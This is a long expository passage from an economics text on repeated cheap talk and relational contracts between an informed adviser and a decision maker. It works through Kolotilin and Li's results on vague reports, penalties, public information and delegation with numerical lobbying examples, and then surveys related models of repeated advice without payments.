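For quadratic payoffs, Kolotilin and Li prove that withholding information raises the joint payoff only if some states are high-conflict and the receiver is highly responsive. In a high-conflict state, the first-best decision lies beyond the receiver's leeway. A highly responsive receiver's favourite decision moves with the state more than twice as fast as the first-best decision does.

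The proof uses the joint payoff that the pair get from the second-best decision when the average state behind a message is m. Write f(m) for the first-best decision and d(m) for the second-best decision. In Example B the joint payoff is

W(m) = ½f(m)² − ½(f(m) − d(m))².

The first term is what the pair would get at the first best, and the second is what they lose by missing it.

If W curves upwards between two states, the sender should report them exactly, because the average of W's values at the two states is higher than its value at their average. If W curves downwards, the value at the average is higher, so the sender and receiver gain from merging the states.

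Let F be the slope of the first-best decision (how much it rises when the state rises by 1), and let R be the slope of the receiver's favourite decision. In Example B, F is 0.4 and R is 1.

- In low-conflict states, the second-best decision is the first best. The second term of W is zero, and the curvature of W is F², which is always positive.
- In high-conflict states, the receiver stays at a fixed distance from her favourite decision, so the second-best decision has slope R. The curvature of W is F² − (R − F)², which simplifies to R(2F − R).

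The expression R(2F − R) is negative exactly when R is greater than 2F. W has no kink at the boundary between high-conflict and low-conflict states, because the loss from missing the first best shrinks smoothly to zero there. So W curves downwards over some interval exactly when there are high-conflict states and R is greater than 2F. In that case, merging the states in that interval raises the joint payoff. Otherwise, no message rule can beat exact reports.

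#### Comparing the slopes

The factor of two comes from how closely the politician's decision follows the state. Over an interval of high-conflict states, her average decision equals her average favourite plus the leeway, whether the advocate reports each state exactly or merges them all. The message rule affects only the slope of her decision against the state, which is R with exact reports and zero with a single message. The ideal slope is F, which is closer to zero than to R when R is more than 2F.

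In Example B, exact reports make the decision rise by 1 for each unit of the state when it should rise by 0.4, an error of 0.6. A single message keeps the decision the same in every state, which reduces the error to 0.4. The politician still falls short of the first best on average, but she no longer overreacts to what voters want.

The reason for vagueness is different in Krishna and Morgan's contracts, where the receiver accepts vague reports because exact ones would earn the sender an information rent. Here, the pair could have exact reports at no net cost but would do better without them.

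#### Why constant bias leads to full separation

In Example A, the politician's favourite decision is θ and the first best is θ + 0.05, so both have a slope of 1. If the leeway were too small for the first best, she would fall short of it by the same amount in every state. Vaguer reports would add errors without changing the average shortfall. Full separation is therefore best whenever the bias is constant, however little the players value the future.

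Voluntary payments make it possible for the sender to report exactly what they know and be believed, and under constant bias the pair wants exact reports. If players with the same preferences could only talk, the sender would have to be vague to be believed.

An adviser may be vague because the receiver would not believe anything more precise, or because vagueness is part of an arrangement that benefits them both. A way to verify his reports would help the pair in the first case but not in the second, because there the payments already let him prove whatever the agreement requires him to reveal.

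### The advocate and the film studio

The first-best decision is a weighted average of what the two players want, so its slope is a weighted average too. Let w be the sender's share of the total weight and s the slope of his favourite decision as a fraction of the receiver's. Then

F/R = 1 − w(1 − s),

and the receiver is highly responsive when w(1 − s) is greater than ½. In Example B the advocate has three quarters of the weight, and his favourite moves a fifth as fast as the politician's, so the product is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

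This condition requires the sender to care more than the receiver does about the decision, because otherwise w is at most ½. It also requires his favourite decision to move less than half as fast as hers. An ideologue with a lot at stake meets both requirements when he deals with a politician who follows the polls but cares less about policy than he does.

Kolotilin and Li suggest the example of tobacco companies, which concealed internal research on lung cancer while lobbying Congress against regulation. The example shows that lobbyists hide information when the conflict is severe, but it is weak evidence for the theory because simple deception would explain the companies' behaviour equally well. In the model, by contrast, the politician knows in which states the advocate will be vague, and she shares the gains from this arrangement.

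A film studio and its director are in the opposite position. The studio knows how well a mainstream film would sell, and its favourite version of the film depends heavily on that. Suppose the director cares mainly about her own vision, so that her favourite changes only a fifth as much with the sales forecast as the studio's does. With equal weights, the first best changes 0.6 times as much as the studio's favourite, so the director responds to the forecast a third as much as she should. She wouldn't respond at all if the studio withheld it, so the studio should always tell her exactly what it knows.

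The same is true of an employee who earns a fixed share of what he produces but bears the whole cost of his effort. In Kolotilin and Li's version, the principal privately knows the return to effort, θ, and the first-best effort is θ. An employee with a 40 per cent share would choose 0.4θ on his own, so the conflict is greatest when effort is most productive. With a leeway of 0.45, he provides the first best in states up to 0.75, but only 0.85 in state 1. The principal should still report the high states exactly, because effort then rises with the return, though too slowly, and this is better than constant effort across those states.

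In all these cases, "best" means best for the two players. The politician in the lobbying example represents the public, and her favourite decision is also the public's. Under the best agreement, she moves policy away from that decision in return for the advocate's money. Kolotilin and Li note that the public would do best in a single meeting where the advocate reported everything and the politician then made her favourite decision.

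### How far the pool should reach

In Example B the high-conflict states are at the bottom, where voters want little deregulation. The advocate should pool an interval of low states into one message, "low", and report all higher states exactly. A single pool is enough. If two neighbouring pools both had averages among the high-conflict states, the advocate and voters would gain by merging them, because W curves downwards there. A pool containing only low-conflict states would be worse than exact reports.

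One might expect the pool to cover only the high-conflict states. It should in fact extend further, which Kolotilin and Li call over-pooling.

To see why, let h be the point below which states are high-conflict, and let c be the upper end of the pool. The average state in the pool is c/2, so the politician chooses c/2 plus the leeway after hearing "low". If the players raise c by a small amount ε, two things change:

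- **The decision after "low" rises.** The average state increases by ε/2, and so does the decision. On average, the decision was below the first best by 0.6(h − c/2). The pool has length c, so the joint payoff rises by ½εc × 0.6(h − c/2).
- **The added states lose the first best.** In those states, the politician used to choose 0.75 + 0.4c and now chooses the lower decision that goes with "low". The difference is 0.6h − 0.1c, and the joint payoff falls by half its square, or ½ε(0.6h − 0.1c)².

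If the pool contains exactly the high-conflict states, then c = h, the gain is ½ε × 0.3h² and the loss is ½ε × 0.25h². The gain is larger, so the pool should include some low-conflict states. These states raise the average, which makes the politician willing to accept a higher decision in all the others.

As the pool grows, the gain eventually falls below the cost. The best cutoff is where the two are equal:

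0.6c(h − c/2) = (0.6h − 0.1c)².

Writing c as a multiple x of h turns this into

0.31x² − 0.72x + 0.36 = 0,

which has the solutions 0.73 and 1.594. The smaller one does not apply, because the added states would themselves be high-conflict and would have no first best to lose. The pool should therefore reach 1.594 times as far as the high-conflict states, provided that this is below 1. If it isn't, the advocate should merge all states and say nothing informative.

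The multiple depends only on how responsive the receiver is. With equally likely states and a = R/F, it is

x = 2(a − 1)[2(a − 1) + √(a(a − 2))] / [3(a − 1)² + 1].

At a = 2, where the receiver just fails to qualify as highly responsive, x equals 1 and there is no over-pooling. x rises to 1.594 at a = 2.5 and 1.76 at a = 3, and approaches 2 as a goes to infinity. It never reaches 2, because the pool's average would then lie at the edge of the high-conflict states. The politician would already choose the first best for that average, so adding more states to the pool could not bring her closer to it.

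When states are not equally likely, the pool's average m is no longer c/2, and the general cutoff condition is

W(m) + W′(m)(c − m) = W(c).

On a graph of W, this means the tangent at the pool's average meets the curve again at the cutoff. If no cutoff below 1 satisfies the condition, complete pooling is best.

The pair loses nothing here from the restriction to monotone rules. Kolotilin and Li show that when W is concave at first and then convex, a sender who could commit to any disclosure policy would also choose a single pool at the bottom. In Example B, payments therefore achieve as much for the pair as full commitment would.

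### Example B as the future matters less

With a leeway of 0.6, the states below 0.25 are high-conflict, and the pool of states reported as "low" ends near 0.40. The politician chooses about 0.80 after "low" and the first best, which is at least 0.91, after any exact report.

The expected loss relative to the first best is 0.00061 per period, compared with 0.00094 under full separation and 0.00081 when only the high-conflict states are pooled. Over-pooling, which adds other states to that pool, therefore provides more than half of the benefit of vagueness. The joint payoff is 0.107 above babbling, so a net discounted surplus of 0.045 requires a discount factor of about 0.30.

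The table repeats the calculation for other leeways. Each row gives a leeway, the discount factor that produces it under the best message rule, and both losses calculated at that same leeway.

| Leeway | Discount factor | High conflict below | Pool ends at | Loss with exact reports | Loss with the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.39 | no such states | no pool | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.0009 | 0.0006 |
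| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.0043 | 0.0028 |
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.0119 | 0.0077 |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.0253 | 0.0179 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1163 | 0.1079 |

Less patient players share less information. Kolotilin and Li prove that this holds generally for a highly responsive receiver who always wants a lower decision than the first best. More patience brings her decisions closer to the first best, so the players make better use of what she learns. Kolotilin and Li also show that the pool shrinks if the receiver becomes less responsive while the leeway, the first best and the set of high-conflict states stay the same.

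Complete pooling is best once the high-conflict states reach 0.627, because 1.594 × 0.627 ≈ 1. At that point the leeway is 0.374 and the discount factor is about 0.15. The politician would still choose the first best in more than a third of the states if she knew which one had occurred, but the pair do better if the advocate tells her nothing.

Pooling has a second benefit at low discount factors. It raises the joint payoff, which makes the relationship more valuable and so increases the leeway. With exact reports and a discount factor of 0.1, the leeway is 0.26 and the pair lose 0.033 per period. If the advocate reveals nothing, the leeway rises to 0.28 and the loss falls to 0.022. The advocate then pays the politician for choosing 0.78 in every period, but pays nothing to make his reports credible.

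If the players will not interact again, the politician always takes her favourite decision given what she knows. Full separation gives the pair 0.342, and complete pooling gives them 0.350. This small difference comes only from the slopes, since the average decision is 0.5 in both cases.

The choice of message rule matters less when the relationship is stronger. At a discount factor of 0.1, choosing the best pool instead of exact reports adds about 0.011 per period, or a tenth of what cooperation could add. At 0.3 it adds about 0.0003, or 0.3 per cent, so a pair with a fairly secure relationship could share everything and lose very little.

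### When the bias changes sign

The politician in Example B always wants a lower decision than the first best. With some advisers, the conflict goes in one direction when the state is low and in the other when it is high.

Suppose an adviser dislikes extreme policies. His favourite decision is 0.4 + 0.2θ, so he wants 0.4 when voters want 0 and 0.6 when they want 1. With the same weights as in Example B, the first best is 0.3 + 0.4θ. The politician's favourite is still θ. All three decisions equal 0.5 when θ = 0.5. The politician's favourite is 0.3 below the first best in state 0 and 0.3 above it in state 1.

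She is again highly responsive, because the slopes are 1 and 0.4. High-conflict states can now occur at both ends, so there can be two pools. Each reaches 1.594 times as far from its end as the high-conflict states do, as long as the two pools do not meet. The best message rule depends on the leeway as follows:

| Leeway | What the adviser should report |
|---|---|
| 0.3 or more | The exact state |
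| Between 0.112 and 0.3 | "Low", "high" or, in the middle, the exact state |
| Between 0.05 and 0.112 | Whether the state is below or above 0.5 |
| Below 0.05 | Nothing |

With a leeway of 0.2, for example, the sender says "low" when the state is below 0.27 and "high" when it is above 0.73, and reports the states in between exactly. As the leeway shrinks, the two pools grow until they meet in the middle at a leeway of 0.112.

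If the players' favourites coincide nearer one end of the range, the conflict is worse at the other end. Kolotilin and Li show that, as the players become less patient, a pool appears first at the end with more conflict. A second pool may later appear at the other end, but in some cases the first spreads over the whole range before that happens.

#### A sudden end to communication

When the leeway is just above 0.05, the politician learns which half the state is in and chooses about 0.30 or 0.70, but when it is just below 0.05, she learns nothing and always chooses 0.5.

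The first-best decision averages 0.4 in the lower half of the state's range and 0.6 in the upper half. With a leeway of 0.05, her decision is too extreme by 0.1 if the adviser reports which half the state is in, and too moderate by 0.1 if he says nothing. With less leeway, an informed decision would be even more extreme, so silence is better.

A sender who could commit to any disclosure policy would gradually reveal less as the leeway shrank. He would still use two messages but make them less informative by sending each in some of the states that belong to the other. With a leeway of 0.05, the average state under his ideal policy would be 0.35 for one message and 0.65 for the other, instead of 0.25 and 0.75. The politician would then choose 0.4 or 0.6, close to the first-best decisions of 0.44 and 0.56. As the leeway fell to zero, the two averages would converge smoothly to 0.5.

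Payments cannot support such messages because the messages are not monotone. The adviser also cannot randomize between the two messages, because he would have to be indifferent between them over a whole range of states, and a payment can make him indifferent in only one. The pair therefore have to choose between a clear division of the states and no information.

Kolotilin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It holds for any continuous distribution of states and any objective that depends only on the average state and curves downwards, then upwards, then downwards again. The best monotone rule takes one of three forms: exact reports in the middle with a pool at each end, two pools that meet, or complete pooling. They apply the result to a government that decides which media outlets to permit in a polarized society. Each outlet tells citizens only whether the government's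 quality is above that outlet's own standard. If the government starts with a full range of outlets, it permits a single moderate one or censors them all.

They also consider a state that can take only finitely many values, with an objective that is first convex and then concave. The optimal policy reveals low states exactly, pools high ones, and may randomize between the two at the boundary state. The best monotone policy has the same boundary but either always reveals that state or always pools it with the high ones.

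For the adviser who dislikes extremes, communication would end even earlier if babbling were the worst punishment available. Once he says nothing, the politician chooses 0.5, as she would under babbling, so the agreement is worth no more than a breach and gives her no leeway. As patience falls, the pair can sustain reports of which half the state is in until the discount factor reaches about 0.24, where the leeway is 0.083. Below that, the whole agreement collapses. Leeways between 0.05 and 0.083 matter only if the players can punish a breach more harshly than by babbling.

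## Setting penalties, public information and decision rights

The discount factors calculated so far for Example B assume that a breach ends cooperation permanently. That is a mild penalty for the advocate, who still gets 0.319 per period under babbling. A harsher penalty could allow less patient players to reach better decisions.

### A fine, and one bad period for refusing it

Kolotilin and Li show that an optimal equilibrium never needs more than one bad period at a time. It works as follows:

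1. At the start of the meeting after a breach, the player who broke the agreement owes the other a fine.
2. If that player pays, the two cooperate as if nothing had happened.
3. If not, they spend that one period in whatever way hurts the refuser most.
4. The fine is due again at the next meeting, and cooperation resumes as soon as the player pays it.

In the politician's bad period, the advocate stays silent and pays her nothing, so she decides on her own. If she gets the whole gain from cooperation and the discount factor is 0.5, she normally receives 0.099 upfront, but after a breach she owes 0.117 instead. At that amount, she is just willing to pay rather than go through a silent period and face the same demand again. The breach therefore leaves her 0.216 worse off at the next meeting, which is worth 0.108 today. Permanent babbling would lower her payoff by the same amount, but with this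 penalty the pair continue to make first-best decisions.

No penalty can hurt her more than this. She can always refuse every payment and choose 0.5, which guarantees her 0.031 per period.

Goldlücke and Kranz had already proved a general version for repeated games with payments. In their scheme too, a bad period follows only when somebody refuses a required payment. Most earlier work on such games had used permanent reversion to a single-meeting equilibrium. In *Renegotiation-Proof Relational Contracts*, Goldlücke and Kranz (2013) study the separate question of whether two players would actually go through with even one bad period.

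### The advocate's bad period

If an advocate refuses to pay his fine, the politician takes the decision that is worst for him among those she can credibly take. In Example B he always wants looser rules than she does, so she goes as far in the other direction as her leeway allows and chooses θ − ℓ. He still has to pay to prove his reports.

With a leeway of 0.75, which is just enough for the first best in every state, she chooses −0.25 when the state is 0.5. A negative decision tightens the present rules. The advocate pays 0.581 for this decision and ends up with −0.811. If he paid nothing, she would assume that the state was 0 and choose −0.75, which would leave him with −0.830. He therefore does better by reporting honestly and paying, even while she is punishing him.

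Over all states, his payoff in a bad period averages −0.805. The decisions account for −0.248 of this and his payments for the rest.

The politician also dislikes this, since −0.25 is 0.75 away from what she wants. But the first-best decision in state 0 is equally far from her favourite, so the future gains that make her accept that decision will also make her accept this one.

Making the sender reveal everything in the bad period is not always the harshest penalty. Exact reports cost him the most in payments, but vague ones lead to decisions that fit the state badly. Exact reports are the harsher choice in Examples A and B. But with a constant bias of 0.05 and no future, the harshest rule pools all states below about 0.89. It gives the sender −0.0885, compared with −0.0858 from babbling and −0.0525 from exact reports. Kolotilin and Li find that, with equally likely states, this pool shrinks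 as the players become more patient and eventually disappears.

#### What the choice of penalty is worth

The table shows how patient the pair in Example B must be to sustain the first best under different penalties. In the first row, the advocate could leave and get 0.4 per period elsewhere, perhaps by working with another politician.

| What a breach leads to | Advocate's payoff per period | Politician's payoff per period | Discount factor needed |
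|---|---|---|---|
| Separation, with an outside option of 0.4 for him | 0.400 | 0.031 | 0.73 |
| Permanent babbling | 0.319 | 0.031 | 0.39 |
| Each player's worst single-meeting equilibrium, for ever | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.15 |
| A fine, backed by one period of the harshest play | −0.805 | 0.031 | 0.05 |

In the third row, a politician who breaks the agreement faces permanent babbling, while an advocate who breaks it has to pay for exact reports in every later meeting without a refund.

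Some theories of relational contracts, including Levin's, fix the outside options. Kolotilin and Li note that their results still hold if these outside payoffs replace the worst equilibrium payoffs. For a given leeway, the message rule stays the same and only the required patience changes. A leeway of 0.6, at which the advocate should pool the states below 0.40, requires a discount factor of 0.30 if the penalty is permanent babbling, but only 0.04 with the harshest penalties. If the harshest penalties are available, the pair in Example B should almost never be vague.

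Whether penalties are available depends on whether the sender can leave. A consultant can drop a client, so his outside option limits how severely the client can penalize him. An advocate on gun policy cares about the policy whoever advises on it, so he can't escape a hostile decision by leaving.

A harsher penalty for the advocate also gives the politician more leeway, which lets her punish him more severely still. In Example B, once the discount factor reaches 0.25, this escalation continues without limit unless his wealth or the available policies are limited. A decision far from both favourites then hurts him so much more than it hurts her that the money he would pay to avoid it is enough to make her carry it out. Figures like 0.05 are therefore better read as a bound on what penalties could do than as a forecast of how lobbyists and politicians behave.

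### Publishing the poll

Suppose that a newspaper publishes the advocate's poll before each meeting, so the politician knows the state without relying on the advocate. Kolotilin and Li prove that this better information never raises the best joint payoff and generally lowers it.

The newspaper doesn't help the pair, because the advocate's payments already let him tell her everything at no net cost. It also takes away some of their ability to punish each other and the option of keeping her uninformed.

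The receiver's penalty becomes milder because she now knows the state even if the sender says nothing. She can therefore choose d = θ, which gives her 0.042 per period instead of 0.031. The sender's penalty also becomes milder, because he no longer has to pay to prove anything. With a leeway of 0.75, his payoff in a bad period rises from −0.805 to −0.248. Because both penalties are milder, the discount factor needed for the first best rises from 0.05 to 0.10.

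Publication also rules out useful pooling. In a single meeting, that lowers the pair's best joint payoff from 0.350 to 0.342.

Even a little public information can do this kind of damage. With a leeway of 0.6, the advocate should say "low" for all states below 0.40, and she then chooses 0.80. If the newspaper reports only whether the state is below 0.2, he can no longer pool states on both sides of that point. When the state is below 0.2, she chooses 0.70, because the pool no longer includes the higher states that raised the average. The expected loss relative to the first best rises from 0.0006 to 0.0009, almost as much as with exact reports. This calculation holds the leeway fixed, so it leaves out the further harm from softer penalties.

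Kolotilin and Li compare the effect on penalties with a 1994 result by Baker, Gibbons and Murphy. In the 1994 model, objective measures of performance can undermine an informal agreement because they leave the parties better off after a breach.

#### When the result can fail

The proof uses a private poll to reproduce whatever the pair could do with a public one, by having the sender reveal the same information and pay for it. This works only if the decisions never fall as the state rises, because otherwise no payments can make the sender report truthfully. The pair's best decisions and the decisions that punish the receiver always meet this requirement. The decisions that punish the sender may not, so the theorem assumes that they do.

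The assumption holds in Example B, where she punishes the advocate by choosing θ − ℓ in every state. It fails for a zealous adviser who wants policy to respond to voters twice as strongly as the politician does. His favourite decision is 2θ − 0.5, so he wants a lower decision than she does in states below 0.5 and a higher one above it. To hurt him most, she would choose θ + ℓ in low states and θ − ℓ in high ones, so her decision would drop by 2ℓ at 0.5. She can do this if the poll is public, but if it is private, he would misreport the state near 0.5 to escape the worse decision.

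Public information therefore makes possible a penalty that private information does not, so the theorem no longer determines which is better. Private information can still be better. If the zealous adviser and the politician have equal weights and the states are equally likely, the first best requires a discount factor of 0.21 with a public poll and at most 0.125 with a private one. With a private poll, the pair can still punish the adviser by combining silence with an extreme decision, which hurts him more at the leeway they need.

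The result also depends on the pair using harsh penalties. Suppose they responded to a breach only by returning permanently to ordinary single-meeting play, which means babbling if the poll is private. In Example B, their joint payoff after a breach would be 0.350 with a private poll and 0.342 with a public one. A breach would therefore leave them slightly worse off with a public poll, so the discount factor needed for the first best would fall from 0.39 to 0.38.

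### Giving the decision to the adviser

Delegation appealed to the politician in Krishna and Morgan's model because it saved her from paying for the advocate's information. That advantage disappears when the advocate can pay her to believe him. Whether she should delegate then depends on which of them is easier to discipline through the relationship.

In a working-paper version of their article, Kolotilin and Li compare leaving the decision to the receiver with giving it to the sender, assuming quadratic payoffs and a receiver who always wants a lower decision than the first best. If both players have the same weight, each would be equally tempted to depart from the first best when in charge. In that case, moving the decision to the sender lowers the best joint payoff. A sender in charge can guarantee himself the payoff from taking his favourite decision in every state. When the receiver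 is in charge, she depends on him for information and he depends on her for the decision, so each can hurt the other more.

When the players' weights differ, the player who cares more about the decision should make it, other things equal, because the first best is closer to that player's favourite. But if the sender has the greater weight, leaving the decision with the receiver may allow useful pooling, which is impossible when the sender decides because the sender already has the information.

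Example B shows both effects. If the advocate decided, his largest temptation would be 0.023, a third of the politician's. But he could guarantee himself 0.455 per period, and even the harshest penalties would sustain the first best only at a discount factor of 0.29 or more, compared with 0.05 when the politician decides.

When the future hardly matters, the pair do better if the sender decides. In a single meeting, they get 0.445 if the sender decides and 0.350 if the receiver does. With the harshest penalties, leaving the decision with the receiver is better once the discount factor exceeds about 0.02. If a breach leads only to permanent single-meeting play, with babbling when the receiver decides, the threshold is about 0.2.

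The politician could also sell the right to decide, one period at a time. Kolotilin and Li find that, with equal weights, this option makes the pair worse off even if they never use it. They could do no better than to leave the decision with her in every period, but they could still trade the right to decide after a breach, so a breach would hurt them less.

### Putting someone in between

A mediator could collect the advocate's reports and choose what to pass on. Mediation helped slightly in Example A when nobody could pay. Kolotilin and Li conclude that mediation cannot improve the relationship when voluntary payments are possible, because the sender should already have as much control over the release of information as possible. In Example B, the advocate's payments already achieve as much as any mediator could.

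Their conclusion is too strong when the conflict changes direction. The adviser who dislikes extremes would ideally send slightly noisy messages, which payments cannot support, but a mediator can add the noise. For example, the adviser could privately tell the mediator whether the state is below or above 0.5, and the mediator could pass on the wrong answer a fifth of the time. With a leeway of 0.05, the politician then chooses 0.4 or 0.6, and the joint payoff is 0.126 instead of 0.125. The adviser has no reason to lie, because he prefers the lower decision when the state is below 0.5 and the higher one when it is above. The gain is tiny, and the pair would have to trust the mediator to follow the rule.

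Intermediaries have a larger role in employment. In *Information Revelation in Relational Contracts*, Fong and Li (2017) find that firms benefit when different people review and pay a worker. The reviewer can then reward good work with the promise of better reviews later as well as a good review now. The mediator's job is different here because reviews describe what the worker has done, whereas the advocate's reports describe the decision ahead. However, in *The Use of Information in Relational Contracts*, an earlier draft on repeated employment, Fong and Li (2009) find that blurring performance signals within each period reduces efficiency.

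### Letting each side check on the other

If the state became public after every decision, for example because an election revealed the voters' wishes, the pair could punish an adviser who had misreported it. They could also try to enforce message rules that payments alone cannot support, such as sending the same message for very low and very high states.

Kolotilin and Li find that the optimal message rule keeps the same form when the receiver is highly responsive and always wants a lower decision than the first best. This is because the sender and receiver would choose a monotone rule even if they could enforce any other.

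The adviser who dislikes extremes could in principle do better. If he said "low" whenever the state was below 0.4 or above 0.9, and "high" otherwise, the average state would be 0.35 after "low" and 0.65 after "high", the same as with the mediator. But in state 0.95 he would gain 0.0135 by saying "high". With a leeway of 0.05, the whole future of the relationship is worth only 0.0003, far too little to deter him. Learning the state afterwards is therefore of limited use when the players value the rest of the relationship so little.

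Hiding the decision from the sender hurts the pair much more, because the politician then always chooses the decision she prefers. Kolotilin and Li conclude that complete pooling is then best if she is highly responsive, and full separation is best if she is not. The pair in Example B would get 0.350 per period however patient they were. Kuvalekar and colleagues study hidden decisions without payments in *Goodwill in communication*.

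Between these extremes, the sender may see the policy as implemented, which equals the receiver's decision plus random noise. In Kolotilin and Li's working paper, the receiver pays the sender a fixed penalty after the meeting only if the implemented policy falls below a cutoff. The largest penalty she can be trusted to pay is the net discounted surplus. A higher decision makes the penalty less likely, so she is willing to choose a somewhat higher one than she prefers.

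Noise reduces this leeway. In Example B, a surplus of 0.070 gives her a leeway of 0.75 if he sees the decision exactly, but only about 0.37 if the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. She also pays the penalty half the time even though she keeps to the agreement, but the pair can offset the average cost with an upfront payment. The rest of the analysis still holds with the smaller leeway.

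### What is good for the pair can be bad for voters

An organisation may want to maximise its members' joint payoff. Kolotilin and Li interpret their results as support for giving information and control to different people. In their working paper, they also suggest why a firm might prevent subordinates from learning elsewhere what their superiors know.

When the pair is a lobbyist and a politician, their joint payoff leaves out the voters, who want d = θ. The voters' loss, measured as half the squared distance between d and θ, averages 0.116 at the pair's first best and 0.042 when the politician decides without advice. The table compares four arrangements for both the voters and the pair. It assumes the harshest penalties and, for a single meeting, the message rule that is best for the pair.

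| Example B | Pair's joint payoff, single meeting | Voters' loss, single meeting | Discount factor at which the pair reach the first best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private poll, politician decides | 0.350 | 0.042 | 0.05 |
| Public poll, politician decides | 0.342 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Private poll, advocate decides | 0.445 | 0.207 | 0.29 |
| Private poll, decision hidden from the advocate | 0.350 | 0.042 | never |

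In a single meeting, publishing the poll hurts the politician and the advocate but gives voters exactly what they want. It also makes the later bargain between the two harder to sustain. If they are patient enough, they still reach the first best, and voters lose 0.116 although everyone knows what they wanted. Hiding the politician's decision from the advocate prevents the bargain altogether, and a secret ballot in a legislature might do the same.

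## Repeated advice when no money can change hands

A civil servant cannot pay his minister to believe him. Without payments, a sender and receiver who meet repeatedly can reward and punish each other only through later decisions and later information. The state is again drawn afresh for every meeting. In the first models below, it also becomes public after the decision, so the receiver can tell whether the sender lied. Learning the state afterward hardly mattered when payments were allowed, because the advocate's payment already showed that his report was true, but without payments something else has to make lying unattractive.

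### A patient receiver and a series of advisers

Alonso and Matouschek (2007), in *Relational delegation*, study a receiver who stays while her advisers come and go. The receiver owns a firm, and the advisers are managers who want to invest more than she does. Each manager deals with her only once, so he will tell the truth only if her decision today makes the truth his best report. The owner has a reason to keep her word, because if she breaks it to one manager, the later ones know it, and from then on she gets only ordinary cheap talk.

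Suppose the politician in Example A meets a new advocate each time. The advocate will report the exact state over some range only if the politician gives him his favourite decision there, θ + 0.1. If she chose anything lower, he would exaggerate. She therefore has to promise a decision 0.1 above her own favourite, and breaking that promise would gain her 0.1², or 0.01.

When all states are equally likely, her best promise is to approve whatever the advocate asks for up to a cap, which is called threshold delegation. In Example A the cap is 0.9. In states below 0.8, she chooses what the advocate wants. In higher states she chooses 0.9, which is what she wants when she knows only that the state is above 0.8. Her expected loss is 0.0087, the same as under the best binding arbitration, but no arbitrator is needed here because her concern for future advice makes her keep her promise.

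She gains by partly giving way to the advocate. Under ordinary talk she chooses 0.15 or 0.65, and her loss is 0.031. If she instead caps decisions at 0.65 and lets the advocate have his favourite whenever it is lower, her loss falls to 0.020. She does worse in some low states, where 0.15 was closer to what she wanted, but much better in the middle, where she used to choose 0.65 for states as low as 0.3. Raising the cap to 0.9 lowers her loss to 0.0087. Removing the cap would raise it again to 0.01, because she would then approve decisions above 1, which she never wants.

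Keeping her word is worth 0.031 − 0.0087, or about 0.022, to the politician in every later meeting, so she resists a temptation of 0.01 if her discount factor is at least 0.31. With payments, a discount factor of 0.015 was enough to keep her to the pair's first best.

The working version of *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) also describes a less patient receiver. If she can be trusted to go only a distance q beyond her own favourite decision, and q is less than the bias b, no exact reports are possible. She offers a short menu of decisions and the adviser picks one. When q is small, she should make the full concession on every item. Each interval is then longer than the one before by 4(b − q) instead of 4b, as if the adviser's bias had shrunk by q. In Example A, a concession of 0.05 allows three intervals, with boundaries at 0.133 and 0.467. The politician's loss is then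 0.018, and a discount factor of 0.17 is enough. If the law allowed it, she would do better to hand over the decision for good, which would reduce her loss to 0.01 and require no trust.

The value of a reputation for giving way depends on which states are common. Let F(θ) be the probability that the state is below θ, and f(θ) its density. Alonso and Matouschek show that threshold delegation is best for a sufficiently patient receiver if F(θ) + b·f(θ) rises with θ throughout. If it falls throughout, she should ignore her advisers and decide alone, however patient she is. This happens when low states are much more common than high ones, because she would be making concessions in the common states to get better decisions in the rare ones. For small biases, threshold delegation is best under any smooth distribution.

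The same working paper briefly considers the reverse case, in which a permanent British civil servant advises one short-lived government after another. If he is patient enough, his best strategy is to report the exact state and let each government make its ideal decision, because no later government would believe him if he lied. This holds even though the governments have no way of rewarding him.

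### Never trusting a liar again

If both players stay, they can sustain a very wide range of agreements. Meng (2021), in *On the value of repetition for communication games*, characterizes the payoffs that a long-lived adviser and a long-lived decision maker can reach as the discount factor approaches 1. Meng allows any set of states and any preferences, and also measures how quickly those payoffs become attainable. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, describe Meng's result as a folk theorem. Folk theorems state that patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than they could secure alone.

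The politician can always guarantee herself the payoff from her own best guess, a loss of 0.083 in Example A. The advocate can guarantee himself very little, because she could ignore him and choose the decision he likes least. The folk theorem therefore allows an outcome in which he tells her the exact state every time and she concedes nothing in return.

The simplest way to sustain truthful advice follows the proverb "fool me once, shame on you; fool me twice, shame on me." The advocate reports truthfully and the politician chooses d = θ, but if he ever lies, she never listens again. In Example A, a lie gains him at most 0.01 today, and the babbling that follows lowers his payoff by 0.083 in every later meeting, so a discount factor of 0.11 is enough to keep him honest.

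Kivinen and Kuzmics doubt that anyone would carry out this threat. A parent who catches a child lying, for example, does not want to disbelieve the child forever. As with the earlier threats of babbling, both players would gain by forgetting the breach, and since they can talk freely, they will presumably agree to do so. An advocate who foresees this therefore has no reason to be honest.

The objection is weaker if the receiver can commit in advance to rules for her future decisions. *Keeping Experts Honest* (Fonseca, 2023) models a research agency that relies on biased peer reviewers and cannot use money to discipline them. The agency can make this commitment, and its best rule is a randomized version of the permanent punishment.

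### What makes a punishment credible

Kivinen and Kuzmics use weak renegotiation-proofness, a test that Farrell and Maskin proposed in 1989. An equilibrium fails the test if, after some history, it prescribes a future that both players like less than the one it prescribes after another history, because they could switch to the better one. Theorists disagree about what a stronger test should require, but few dispute that a credible agreement has to pass this one.

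Under this test, while one player is being punished, the other must do at least as well as in normal times. Otherwise both would be worse off than usual and would want to end the punishment.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can meet this requirement. The player who cheated has to cooperate for a while as the victim defects, so the victim gains from the punishment and does not want to cut it short. Advice is different if the politician normally gets her ideal outcome, because a punishment would have to be just as good for her. That is possible only if she learns the state and chooses d = θ, exactly as before. An advocate who lied during such a punishment would get his own favourite decision in nine tenths of the states and lose nothing by lying.

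Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that the receiver cannot get close to her ideal payoff either. To get almost everything she wants, she must act almost exactly as she would if she believed the sender, and he can exploit that almost as well as he could exploit full belief. So there is a fixed gap between her ideal and the best she can get in any agreement that passes the test, however patient the players are.

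The theorem requires only that the receiver have a single best decision in each state, a different one for each state, and that the sender sometimes prefer another. It matters that the best decision is unique because a receiver who was indifferent between two decisions could punish the sender by choosing the one he hated, without making herself worse off.

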